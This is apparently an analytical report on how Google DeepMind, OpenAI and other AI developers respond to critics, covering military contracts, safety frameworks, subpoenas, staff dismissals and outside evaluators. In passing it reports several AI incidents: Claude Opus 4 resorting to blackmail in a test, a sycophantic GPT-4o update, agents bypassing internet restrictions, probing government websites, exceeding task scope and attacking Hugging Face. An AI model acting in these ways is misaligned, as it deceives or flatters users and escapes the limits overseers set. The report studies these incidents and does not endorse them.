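Google has made at least one much larger concession to critics. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used AI to analyse drone footage, and several resigned. Google gave up the project and published AI principles that, for more than six years, ruled out building weapons and certain kinds of surveillance technology.

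On 4 February 2025, Google deleted its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It published the second version of its safety framework the same day. Hassabis co-wrote the post explaining the decision, which cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change, but Google did not reverse it.

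Staff had continued to protest. In 2024 some held sit-ins over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI to Israel. Google dismissed some of the protesters, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

On 27 April 2026, more than 600 employees asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work. Over 20 directors and vice presidents signed the request openly. Google signed a classified agreement with the Pentagon within hours, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). The contract allows "any lawful government purpose" and excludes autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance unless humans oversee them. Google cannot veto the government's lawful operational decisions, and Common Dreams' *600+ Workers Protest* says Google must reportedly adjust its safety settings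 when the government asks. Google said it was proud to support national security alongside other leading AI companies.

*Why I Left Google DeepMind* is researcher Alex Turner's account of fighting the deal from inside the company. He wanted to build up an "internal cost" for Google, an application of the concession rule. He lobbied Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who did sign a court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. Turner says that senior managers insisted Google wouldn't give in, that nobody evaluated the framework he proposed, and that Hassabis maintained after the signing that Google's AI principles hadn't changed. Turner lost the argument, and the managers might describe these events differently.

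In 2018, the Maven petitioners made up nearly 5% of Alphabet's roughly 85,000 employees, while the 600 were about 0.3% of roughly 190,000. This understates the weight of the 600, because many of them worked at DeepMind and would be harder to replace. Refusing had also become riskier, since the Pentagon had just labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and some of Google's cloud customers sell to the military. The money alone is a poor explanation, since press reports put the maximum value of such deals at $200 million, about 0.05% of Alphabet's annual revenue.

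A refusal by Google wouldn't have kept AI off the Pentagon's classified networks either. On 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies, including Google, that had agreements to provide AI for those networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

A Google director resigned in June, saying that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Two DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned in October. Liguori had worked on electricity grids but objected to current military contracts, as Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. She told the BBC that colleagues feared retaliation if they spoke up. Google answered that it has dedicated channels for concerns and strict rules against retaliation, according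 to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Liguori had helped organise protests for a year and concluded that petitions weren't enough and that staff should have gone on strike.

### A laboratory inside a larger company

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and reportedly promised its founders not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. The founders later spent years seeking more legal independence, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had refused. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory and made the combined group responsible for Gemini. Koray Kavukcuoglu is now both a senior vice president at Google DeepMind and Google's chief AI architect, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*. Combining these roles makes it hard for the laboratory to ignore Google's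 product schedule.

Google DeepMind still has many people who take AI risk seriously. Fortune (2026) reported that its head of AI safety signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026. Such people can improve a safety report, because they or their colleagues write it, but they have much less say over a cloud contract. The lawmakers addressed their letter to Hassabis, while the staff who opposed the Pentagon deal had to address theirs to Pichai. Pichai is not solely to blame, though, since Hassabis had publicly defended dropping the weapons pledge.

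The Future of Life Institute wrote in July 2026 that it was unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council says it monitors emerging risks, reviews safety assessments and puts protections in place, but it could do all of that without the power to stop a release. If only the top executives have that power, critics have to persuade people who are also responsible for the advertising and cloud businesses, and whom Alphabet's two founders can protect with their votes.

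### Which demands work on Google

Google has given way most readily when a demand took little effort to meet and anyone could see whether it had complied. A missing model card is easy to notice, and a better one takes some staff time and risks some embarrassment. When Anthropic published a 120-page report on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the headlines were about the model resorting to blackmail in a test. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, worried that the backlash would make other companies less open, but Google published much longer reports afterwards. Google has been less forthcoming when outsiders didn't know there was anything to ask about. For example, it disclosed Gemini's break-ins during tests only when a newspaper asked.

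A timetable for safety reports would also have been easy to set and easy to check, but Google didn't offer one. It may prefer to publish on time without promising to, because any later delay would break the promise. Google had already had to delete its weapons pledge in public.

Giving governments access before release is a bigger concession because it can delay a launch. In 2025 the UK institute got access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release. By the autumn of 2026 Google was taking part in the American government's voluntary process for pre-release access while withholding Argon from most customers. The Indian Express reports that Google wanted to avoid a standoff like Anthropic's. If so, Google made this concession to avoid conflict with a government that could hurt its business, and the campaigners who had asked for earlier testing benefited.

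The demand to refuse classified work was the hardest for Google to accept. Limits on how the Pentagon uses Gemini would have been easier, but the work is secret, so neither the staff nor the public could check whether the Pentagon followed them. For this reason, the employees wrote in their letter that only a complete refusal could guarantee that Google stayed out of harms from such work.

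## Has OpenAI become less sensitive to criticism as it grew?

OpenAI has grown fast enough to be compared with itself at very different sizes. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, put its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at about $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion.

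One view is that revenue, investors and a new corporate form have made OpenAI less responsive to critics. The rival view is that a bigger company responds more often because it has more audiences, though it responds less to people worried about AI catastrophe. The concession rule suggests how growth could have some of both effects.

Suppose a complaint would cost the company ten recruits worth $1 million each, and meeting it would delay by two weeks a model expected to bring in 10% of annual revenue. If annual revenue is $2 billion, the delay costs about $7.7 million, less than losing the recruits, so the company delays the model. If annual revenue is $70 billion, the delay costs about $269 million, so the company doesn't. But if the complaint would instead drive away customers who provide 1% of revenue, the company would lose $20 million at the smaller size and $700 million at the larger,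 so it would delay the model in both cases.

So growth should lead a company to give more weight to customers and less to staff, unless staff become more valuable too. Staff have become somewhat more valuable, since in 2025 companies were reportedly offering a few star researchers $100 million or more. Ten recruits worth that much would justify the delay even at $70 billion.

### Disputes from 2023 to 2026

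The table uses the six-step scale: silence (1), attack (2), reassuring words (3), disclosure (4), written policy change (5) and a costly change in conduct (6).

| Date and annualised revenue | Critic and complaint | First reply | Furthest step | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023, $2bn | Open letter asking for a six-month pause in training | About two weeks | 3 | Altman said GPT-5 wasn't in training; work on the next frontier model had begun by May 2024 |
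| May 2024, $6bn | Former staff, over their equity | 1 day | 6, at little cost | Yes |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, over resources for safety | 1 day | 3 | Outsiders can't check |
| June 2024 | "Right to Warn" letter | 1 day | 5, a policy against retaliation | Still in writing; its value is disputed |
| July 2024 | Senators, over safety testing | 9 days | 6, early access for government testers | Yes |
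| December 2024 | Civic groups and two states, over nonprofit control | About four months | 6 | Yes |
| April 2025, over $20bn | Safety researchers, over a weaker safety framework | No change to the framework | None | Not applicable |
| April 2025 | Users, over a flattering model | 2 days | 6 | Yes |
| August 2025 | Users, over the removal of GPT-4o | 1 day | 6 | Until February 2026 |
| August–October 2025 | Nonprofits, over the restructuring | Subpoenas | 2 | No public withdrawal |
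| February 2026, near $70bn by September | The public, over the Pentagon contract | 3 days | 6, at little cost | No reported reversal |
| July 2026 | Hugging Face, over the attack | 4 days to trace its own agents | 6, pauses in training | The August pause lasted two weeks |
| September 2026 | Amodei, over outside evaluators | Same day | 6, less than promised | Too early to tell |
| October 2026 | Three dismissed researchers | 1 day | 3 | Not applicable |

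OpenAI's first replies didn't slow down as it grew. Altman answered within about a day in several of the 2024 disputes and on the same day in September 2026. The list probably makes the company look more responsive than it is, because unanswered complaints seldom become well-known disputes.

The clearest example of a lasting concession from when OpenAI was smaller followed the senators' 2024 letter, which asked whether the company would give the government its next major model to test before release. Nine days later, Altman announced early access for the US AI Safety Institute, as The Hindu's *ChapGPT-maker OpenAI partners with AI Safety Institute* reported. OpenAI's later post *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes continuing work with the institute's successor and its British equivalent. OpenAI would also soon need officials' goodwill for its restructuring, so the letter may not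 have been the only reason for the concession.

OpenAI's reply to the "Right to Warn" letter shows that customers already mattered. A spokesperson told Techopedia that safe systems were "critical to our business model" because 92% of the *Fortune* 500 used its tools and wouldn't subscribe to unsafe ones. The spokesperson also mentioned an anonymous hotline and question sessions with the board. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises to protect staff who raise concerns in good faith from retaliation. Nine months after the policy's date, OpenAI and the researchers it had dismissed were arguing about whether it had kept that promise.

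### The clause about rivals

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework, with a new clause saying that it "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

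A reasonable argument for the clause is that if a rival's model already gives anyone the same dangerous help, OpenAI protects few people by withholding its own. OpenAI would also have to announce any adjustment, so critics could challenge it. But OpenAI alone decides whether the conditions hold, and the clause lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. Anthropic had adopted a similar exception six months earlier, so OpenAI was following a company with a better reputation for safety.

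Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the company no longer required safety tests of some customised versions of its models, a change it had left out of its own summary. OpenAI also stopped treating persuasion as a category of catastrophic risk, and said it would handle the problem through its usage rules. Four days before the new framework came out, the *Financial Times* had reported that testers were getting days to examine models instead of months. The day after the framework came out, OpenAI released the o3 model, whose system card was the first under the new version. None of this led OpenAI to restore the old terms that year.

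A journalist's question may have affected when the framework appeared. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI published it shortly after the newsletter asked about Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had quietly stopped leading the preparedness team weeks earlier. His predecessor had also moved without a public announcement. The document must have taken longer than that to write, so the question could at most have sped up its release. The company said Candela had been closely involved in preparing the framework and that a committee now oversaw the work.

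### The flattering update

Ten days after publishing the framework, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Over the weekend, users posted examples of the model praising absurd business ideas and encouraging people who said they had stopped taking their medication. On Sunday 27 April, Altman agreed that recent updates had made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on Monday and published an explanation on Tuesday.

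OpenAI published a longer account on 2 May. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been keeping flattery in check. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but users in a trial liked it, and OpenAI went ahead. It called this "the wrong call" and promised to let behaviour problems block future launches.

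OpenAI had good reasons to concede quickly, because it still had the previous version, anyone could reproduce the fault, and the complaints came from users. Conceding did mean giving up a version that the company's own trial had suggested users would like. It is a little odd to call this a response to AI safety critics, because most of the critics were annoyed customers.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and users who were attached to the older model protested. Altman promised within about a day to restore it for paying customers, and OpenAI did not finally retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026. OpenAI was very responsive to criticism in this case, but it responded by bringing back a model that many safety researchers would have been glad to see go.

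### Subpoenas to nonprofit critics

In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy went to the home of Nathan Calvin and served a subpoena that OpenAI had issued in its court fight with Elon Musk. Calvin is a lawyer at Encode, a small nonprofit that campaigned for California's AI safety law, SB 53, and against OpenAI's restructuring. He made the subpoena public on 10 October and said it demanded his private messages about SB 53. NBC News counted seven nonprofits that had received subpoenas from OpenAI, and Transformer's *A deal not worth making* noted that there were more subpoenas than people had realised. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, another recipient, said OpenAI had asked his group to identify everyone it had spoken to about the restructuring, including journalists and former employees.

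Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that after Musk sued to stop the restructuring, several groups had also opposed it, and Encode had filed a brief supporting his case. He said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding these groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Calvin said that Musk didn't fund Encode.

Kwon's explanation could justify asking about money and contacts with Musk, and companies routinely use subpoenas to find out who is behind a lawsuit. It is a much weaker explanation for requesting messages about a state safety bill. Whatever its motive, a large company can pay for such a dispute far more easily than a nonprofit with a handful of staff. The subpoenas therefore belong at the second step, an attack on the critic, even if OpenAI's lawyers regarded them as ordinary litigation.

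Some OpenAI staff objected. Joshua Achiam, the company's head of mission alignment, wrote on X that "this doesn't seem great", adding that he was possibly risking his career by saying so. He argued that OpenAI shouldn't become a frightening power. He kept his job, and became chief futurist when the company dissolved his team the following February. His public dissent may have made colleagues feel safer about speaking up, at least until the dismissals of October 2026.

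### The pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI made more costly changes to its own work in the second half of 2026 than in any earlier period on the list. Criticism and accidents came at the same time, so it is hard to tell which caused the changes. One way to separate their effects is to ask what OpenAI would probably have done if nobody outside the company had found out about the accidents.

| 2026 | What OpenAI did | What came before | Likely main cause |
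|---|---|---|---|
| By July | Suspended an internal model that worked unattended for long periods, then restored limited access | Unwanted actions by the model | The incident |
| 4 August | Disclosed that tests by two outside partners had gone beyond their limits | Anthropic's disclosure five days earlier | Partly reputation |
| August | Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face | The incident, with criticism adding pressure |
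| 26 August | Let outsiders publish a report on the attack | The same | Reputation |
| By 25 September | Paused training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools | An agent got round internet restrictions on 20 September | The incident |
| Late September | Dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests | The test results |

OpenAI described the first of these itself in July. It said that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, and that it had added monitoring and given users more control before restoring access. A company has good reason to stop a model that misbehaves on its own computers, even if no one criticizes it. That reason also applies to the August pause, which OpenAI announced eight days before the outside report appeared.

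OpenAI (2026) presented the incidents during its partners' tests as a reason for the industry to work more closely with evaluators. Staying silent would have been riskier after Anthropic's announcement, because journalists were already asking other developers whether the same had happened to them.

The September pause was the broadest, and accounts of its cause differ. OpenAI tied it to the agent that had bypassed its internet restrictions, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Either way, OpenAI was responding to something its models had done. It said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. How long to wait was also a legal question. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI's promises to California and Delaware cover decisions about restarting training after a partial fix.

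GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of restraint by OpenAI. According to a headline in ITPro, the agent hadn't stayed within the scope of its tasks. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI had overruled its testers' doubts about GPT-4o, though the comparison isn't quite fair because a flattering chatbot is less alarming than an agent that exceeds its authority. Outsiders couldn't have criticised Astra for failing tests they hadn't seen, but criticism could still have mattered indirectly. Another accident that autumn would have hurt OpenAI far more than one in the spring, with the attack on Hugging Face still in the news and California investigating it.

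Concern for its reputation influenced OpenAI most in the case of the outside report on Hugging Face. OpenAI let in two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, when it could have repaired its systems and published only its own account. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days on site and were invited back twice, for six days in all. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and discloses this.) The three researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and admitted that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Their report was limited, but it revealed much about the scale of an embarrassing failure.

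### What OpenAI promised in September

Outside testing of OpenAI's models had been growing for years. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) in a survey that it had worked with METR, Apollo Research and others, and that it reported their findings in its own system cards "where possible and relevant". From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood each placed one researcher at OpenAI to test the system that monitors its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI's staff accompanied the researchers on site, their laptops never left the premises, and the public got a broad summary of a 61-page report. The two groups couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't checked.

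On 12 September Altman made a much bigger promise, that outside evaluators would have access like that of employees. The company's language then became more cautious. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ten days later the company published four areas and seven principles for assessors, including time for OpenAI to fix problems before anyone published them. On 9 October, defending the dismissals, OpenAI said that it was finalising contracts and remained committed to "embedding external assessors". The statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, doesn't mention access like that of employees. The agreements came on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's promise.

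### What the four assessors got

| Assessor | What it will examine | Time | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports, after OpenAI has asked for redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated | Findings, after redactions |
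| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are any good | Six weeks from early December | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Not stated | Selected findings; its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

This takes much more work than the summer's review. Apollo's team alone accounts for about 100 person-weeks, compared with about six for METR and Redwood in July and August. The assessors can also say more about their limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the conditions of its work an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but cannot ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable.

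The rules for conversations with staff are stricter. Apollo can publish something an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so. These rules protect OpenAI from rumours, but they also give it some control over the kind of evidence most likely to embarrass it.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms unusually openly. It says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about it, although internal use is one of the main reasons for putting evaluators inside a company. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined. Transluce accepts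 no payment. It will send the complete report to the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee, which can also hear its complaints.

The outside groups also differ in how independent they are. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's part looked like contract work, and mentioned a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed training run, but OpenAI admitted in a footnote that this was narrower than METR had proposed. OpenAI and METR also plan a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring, once they agree on what it should cover.

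### The objections and OpenAI's answer

Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, wrote that Altman had made "an awkward overpromise" in September and that OpenAI now hoped to back out of it without much notice. He thought auditors needed real employee-level access rather than a contract for a specific job. Balesni said that in his last week at OpenAI he had watched outside auditors haggle over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise, and nobody had a good answer. All three argued that the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to.

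Their dismissal gives them a reason to think badly of the company, but others made similar complaints. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to tell OpenAI before any serious conversation. That rule would discourage anyone who feared retaliation from contacting the team, especially six weeks after the dismissals. Mowshowitz added that none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

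OpenAI responded that the industry has no standards for embedded assessments yet. It said that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors and that they can ask to speak to other employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. AI companies also fear that evaluators could pass trade secrets to rivals, according to CNA.

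The fear of losing secrets is reasonable, since METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. But Anthropic runs the same risk, and a month earlier it gave METR's researchers broader access while withholding details of its model architecture. Altman could also have mentioned these difficulties on 12 September. The simplest explanation is that he made the promise within a few hours, the company's lawyers and security staff then had to negotiate the terms, and the result was closer to what they wanted. If so, OpenAI was very sensitive to criticism when he made the promise and much less so over the next two months.

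### Whether sensitivity fell

OpenAI still seems to care what people think. It replies quickly, and in 2026 it let outsiders into its offices on terms it had never offered before. But when it has given something up, it has mostly done so in response to users, government officials and people worried about their pay. Safety researchers usually got reassurance. They got more in the report on Hugging Face and the November agreements, but those followed an accident that had alarmed everyone else as well.

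OpenAI was already somewhat insensitive to criticism when it was smaller, so growth can't be the whole explanation. In May 2024, when its revenue was less than a tenth of its 2026 level, it gave way to criticism over employee equity but offered Leike only reassurance about safety. By then it had lost many of the people most likely to press for change from inside. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight recent departures among staff known for their concern about safety. Of the ten main contributors to a December 2023 announcement of safety research grants, only three were still at the company.

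Safety researchers have also raised their demands. In 2024 they wanted a hotline and the right to criticise their former employer, and by 2026 they wanted outsiders to read internal messages. A company could be as responsive as before and still refuse more often because people were asking it for more.

OpenAI's sensitivity to criticism seems to have shifted between audiences more than it has fallen. Its treatment of individual critics has become harder to predict. Achiam publicly criticised the company and stayed, while three researchers with similar concerns lost their jobs a year later, for reasons OpenAI has only partly explained. Its promises have also become less reliable, since the November agreements gave less than Altman had offered.

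OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027, with more access and information on how test results affect model release decisions. They haven't settled the details. If it goes ahead on those terms, Altman's pledge will look delayed rather than abandoned.

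## Do critics succeed only because they pick companies that listen?

OpenAI has made many concessions partly because so many people have complained to it. Campaigners have limited time, and research on boycotts suggests that some of them target companies they expect to give way. If critics of AI do the same, most concessions will come from companies with a reputation for listening. A lack of concessions from other companies will then be weak evidence that they ignore criticism, because hardly anyone will have asked them for anything.

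### Ten concessions against one

Suppose critics run 50 campaigns against one developer and five against another, and each developer concedes to 20% of them. The first makes ten concessions and the second makes one. Newspaper readers, who hear about concessions more often than failed campaigns, will think the first is ten times as responsive.

Luck matters more when there are few campaigns. A developer that concedes 20% of the time still has a 33% chance of conceding nothing in five campaigns (0.8 to the fifth power). If it conceded only 5% of the time, the chance would be 77%. So five refusals in a row are weak evidence that a developer is stubborn.

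The bias can also work in the opposite direction, because critics may ask more of a company that listens. For example, a company that listens might grant 40% of small requests and 10% of large ones, while a stubborn rival grants 20% and 5%, respectively. If critics make only large requests to the first company and only small ones to its rival, they will succeed more often with the rival (20%) than with the company that listens (10%).

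Anyone comparing success rates needs to know why critics chose each target and what they asked for. *Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets* (Lenox and Eesley, 2009) examines activists' choice of target together with the firm's response, using environmental campaigns against American firms from 1988 to 2003. Nobody seems to have done the same for criticism of AI developers.

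### Counts of criticism

Nobody seems to have published a count of safety campaigns against each AI developer either. The available counts measure other things.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* counts reports of harm. Among incidents since 2015 involving the ten most frequently reported developers, OpenAI accounts for 14% and Meta for 10%. The developer is unknown in almost half of all reported incidents. OpenAI's number rose sharply in 2023, after it launched ChatGPT, so the count partly reflects how many people use a product. TIME adds that Meta is implicated when scams circulate on Facebook or Instagram, which is weak evidence about Meta's own models.

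Forum posts are an even rougher measure. The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, listed about 130 posts under "Anthropic" by late November 2026. Fewer than 15 have plainly critical titles. Many of the others discuss the Pentagon dispute, Claude or how to give away money from the company's stock market listing. The post with the most votes accuses Anthropic of not being candid about its connection to effective altruism, which isn't a complaint about dangerous models. Some of Anthropic's early investors had ties to the movement, so the forum's members have more reason to write about it than about most of its rivals.

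Critics may also be relying on an old reputation. *How much of AI labs research is safety*, which counts companies' research output, concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company dates mostly from 2023 and that people judging by recent output might not rank it ahead. The author warns that the count treats every publication as equal, a serious weakness.

Even a good count of criticism would show only how many chances a company had to respond, not whether the complaints were fair or how many the company refused. Shareholder proposals come closer to a full record because refusals are as visible as concessions. *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* (McDonnell, King and Soule, 2015) tracks every proposal on a social issue that activist shareholders submitted to 300 large American firms from 1993 to 2009. A firm could concede, put the proposal to a vote, or ask the Securities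 and Exchange Commission for permission to exclude it. In 2003, for example, Gillette conceded to a proposal on environmental risk that it could probably have excluded. Of the five AI developers, though, only Meta and Google DeepMind's parent have been publicly traded long enough to have much of a record like this.

### Criticism that makes a company listen

McDonnell and colleagues also found that activists can make firms more receptive, in addition to choosing receptive ones. Firms that activists frequently targeted were more likely to create a board committee on social responsibility or publish a report on it. These firms then became more receptive to later demands, partly because the committees and reports gave critics and independent directors more ways to press for change.

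Their main example is Nike, which for years denied responsibility for conditions in its suppliers' factories. After protests at more than 40 universities in the late 1990s, it adopted a code of conduct, audited the factories more than 600 times in five years, and created a board committee in 2001. A campaigner who now chooses Nike because it listens is benefiting from earlier campaigns.

Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. The safety and security committee it set up amid the departures of May 2024 later asked it twice to delay releases. Facebook is a counterexample, because it created the Oversight Board after its early scandals but later became less willing to give way. McDonnell and colleagues note that receptive firms may become less receptive when their openness attracts more proposals, which resembles Zuckerberg's complaint about apologising.

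### Companies that change quietly

A company's public response to criticism doesn't always reflect what it has changed. Anthropic froze changes to its training environments in April 2026 but described the freeze in its security post only at the end of August. Someone judging the company in June by what it had published would probably have missed one of its more burdensome safety measures of the year. A company that never writes such posts could do the same thing and get no credit.

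Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept their White House promises without publishing any proof. Members of the Frontier Model Forum had an average score of 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other companies. The forum publishes technical reports intended partly to help companies comply with voluntary commitments, so its members may be better at both doing the work and documenting it. Fourteen of the sixteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, many because they made no models of that kind.

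Companies that publish more also give critics more to criticise. According to the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm, companies are often best placed to record AI failures, but a record of harm can also help anyone who wants to sue. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar cases pending. A cautious lawyer could advise a company to fix a problem without announcing it, which would look like indifference to outsiders.

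Graders also have trouble interpreting a lack of reported cases. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba for treating whistleblowers in ways that didn't match their policies, but they had no reported cases to assess at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Some reviewers said there was little to evaluate at these three companies, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation. All three got an F for governance, so publishing little didn't protect their grades.

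### When every company gets the same request

The simplest way to keep critics from choosing their targets is to ask every company for the same thing at the same time. The institute does this in its survey. In 2026, five of the nine companies answered, and critics' choice of targets can't explain why the other four didn't.

But the survey doesn't support the usual contrast between developers that respond to criticism and those that don't either, since xAI has answered it as often as OpenAI and more often than Anthropic. Amodei's September proposal asked for more than a completed form, and Altman was the only rival leader who replied with a specific commitment. So companies do respond differently when critics approach all of them, but the differences are smaller than a list of famous concessions suggests.

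Another method, used in *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026), is to compare how often the same companies took public positions in the months before and after a campaign group targeted them. The earlier months help show whether a company was already changing when the campaign began. The analysis uses more than 119,000 observations, each covering one company in one month in relation to one campaign. A study of five AI developers would have far fewer observations. OpenAI also rarely goes six months without criticism, so there is hardly a quiet period to use for comparison.

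### Five companies and the proposed explanations

The table sets the five developers against the proposed explanations. It leaves out regulation because the main AI laws apply to all five.

| Company | Public safety mission | Many safety-minded staff who speak up | One founder holds most votes | Leader ran a social network through scandals | Leader warns of AI catastrophe | Main source of revenue | Index score, July 2026 |
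|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Businesses | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Consumers and businesses | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Advertising, through Google | 2.01 |
| Meta | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Advertising | 1.32 |
| xAI | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Consumers, businesses and advertisers | 0.65 |

Each explanation has at least one awkward case.

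OpenAI has a public mission to benefit humanity, but it subpoenaed nonprofit critics and kept a weaker safety framework that its former staff had criticised.

Alphabet's two founders can together outvote all other shareholders, yet Google has given way to critics on documents. Founder control may matter less at Alphabet because neither founder runs the company, but Meta's score rose under Zuckerberg, who both controls and runs Meta.

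A leader's fear of AI evidently isn't enough to make a company do well on the index. Musk has long feared AI, but xAI failed, and the reviewers found the company largely silent on policy apart from his personal support for SB 1047. Zuckerberg has been much more dismissive of such fears, but the reviewers saw Meta's attitude to risk shift after it reorganised its AI leadership.

The type of customer a developer serves does not by itself explain its score. Google DeepMind's parent company and Meta both earn most of their revenue from advertising, but the two developers' scores differ by 0.69 points. xAI sells to businesses, as Anthropic does, but scored far lower.

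### Mistral and Z.ai

Mistral's record suggests that business customers and strict law are not always enough to make a developer careful. The French company sells to businesses and operates under the EU's AI Act, but it came last in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, with a score of 0.33. It got an F in five of the six areas and a D- in information sharing, and it didn't answer the survey. The reviewers called it the company most dismissive of the risks of advanced AI.

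Mistral told Axios that it publishes its models' weights, so businesses can adapt the models and build the safety controls they need. It also said that letting a few companies decide "behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" was itself a risk, and that open models that outsiders can examine are a check on that power.

This is a serious argument, and the index does seem to disadvantage open models in places. One indicator is whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards by retraining it, which is very hard once anyone can download the weights. Outsiders can also test an open model without the developer's permission, whereas evaluators have had to negotiate with OpenAI for access. But a customer's controls don't restrain someone who downloads the model to misuse it, and the developer can't take the model back. Open weights also don't prevent a company from publishing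 a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, and Mistral had published neither.

The test of European law is also less clear than it looks, because the institute stopped collecting evidence two months before the European Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Mistral was in the index for the first time, so its one low score can't show whether it responds to criticism. But the score shows that a developer can do poorly without having run a scandal-hit social network, which counts against past scandals as a complete explanation.

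The Chinese developer Z.ai answered both the first survey and the 2026 one, even though it has no published safety framework. The reviewers described leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity", and Z.ai's grade fell from D to D- between the last two editions. Alibaba didn't answer and scored 0.87, against Z.ai's 0.88, so cooperation with the survey is weak evidence of a company's practices.

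Chinese law may explain why Chinese developers publish few voluntary promises, but it doesn't explain why Z.ai answered, because Alibaba and DeepSeek work under the same system and didn't answer. The government can require security assessments before a release, fine a company up to 5% of its turnover or remove its app from stores. The institute suggests that companies under such rules may make fewer public commitments partly because they deal with regulators through other channels. If so, Z.ai might respond to officials in ways that Western critics never see, and an index built mainly on public documents would miss those responses.

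### Factors that occur together

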